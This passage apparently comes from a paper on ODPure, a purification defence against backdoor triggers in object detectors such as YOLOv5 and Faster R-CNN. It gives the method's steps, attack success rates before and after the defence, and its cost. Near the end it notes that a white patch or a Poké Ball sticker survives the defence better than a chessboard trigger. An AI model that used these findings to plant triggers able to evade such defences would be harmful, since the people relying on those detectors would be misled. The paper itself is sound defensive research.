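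4. Group overlapping boxes of the same class, keep groups with at least ten boxes, and report the most confident box in each.

The method relies on some image changes breaking triggers while others don't. Blur may destroy a chessboard trigger that a change of contrast leaves intact, while real objects lose accuracy more evenly and are still detected in most altered copies. TRACE relies on triggers being more stable than real objects. Both assumptions can hold because blending in a faint background leaves the trigger pattern readable, while heavy blur doesn't.

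This table shows success rates before and after the defence, as percentages.

| Attack | YOLOv5, VOC | Faster R-CNN, VOC | YOLOv5, COCO | Faster R-CNN, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 87.7 → 2.0 | 94.6 → 17.4 | 94.6 → 1.5 | 91.9 → 16.3 |
| Disappearance | 96.5 → 20.8 | 69.3 → 18.9 | 99.9 → 25.4 | 81.7 → 28.0 |
| Generation | 65.1 → 0.0 | 98.4 → 0.0 | 99.8 → 0.0 | 95.4 → 0.0 |

After the defence, mAP was never more than 2.7 points below the clean baseline. Disappearance was the hardest attack to undo, possibly because a hidden object has to reappear in about ten copies, while a phantom only has to vanish from most of them. The defence also needs 45 restorations and 45 detector runs for each picture. That may be acceptable for checking recorded footage, but it would be hard to do on every frame in a moving car.

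*ODPure* changes the image without inspecting the model or its training data, so correct annotations give the attacker no advantage against it. The choice of trigger matters more. A plain white patch resisted the corruptions better than the chessboard, and a Poké Ball sticker raised the generation attack's success after the defence from zero to between 6.7% and 29.2%. The restoration model may redraw the sticker because it resembles a real object. A copyright mark, which also works as a scattered patch, might survive the same way.
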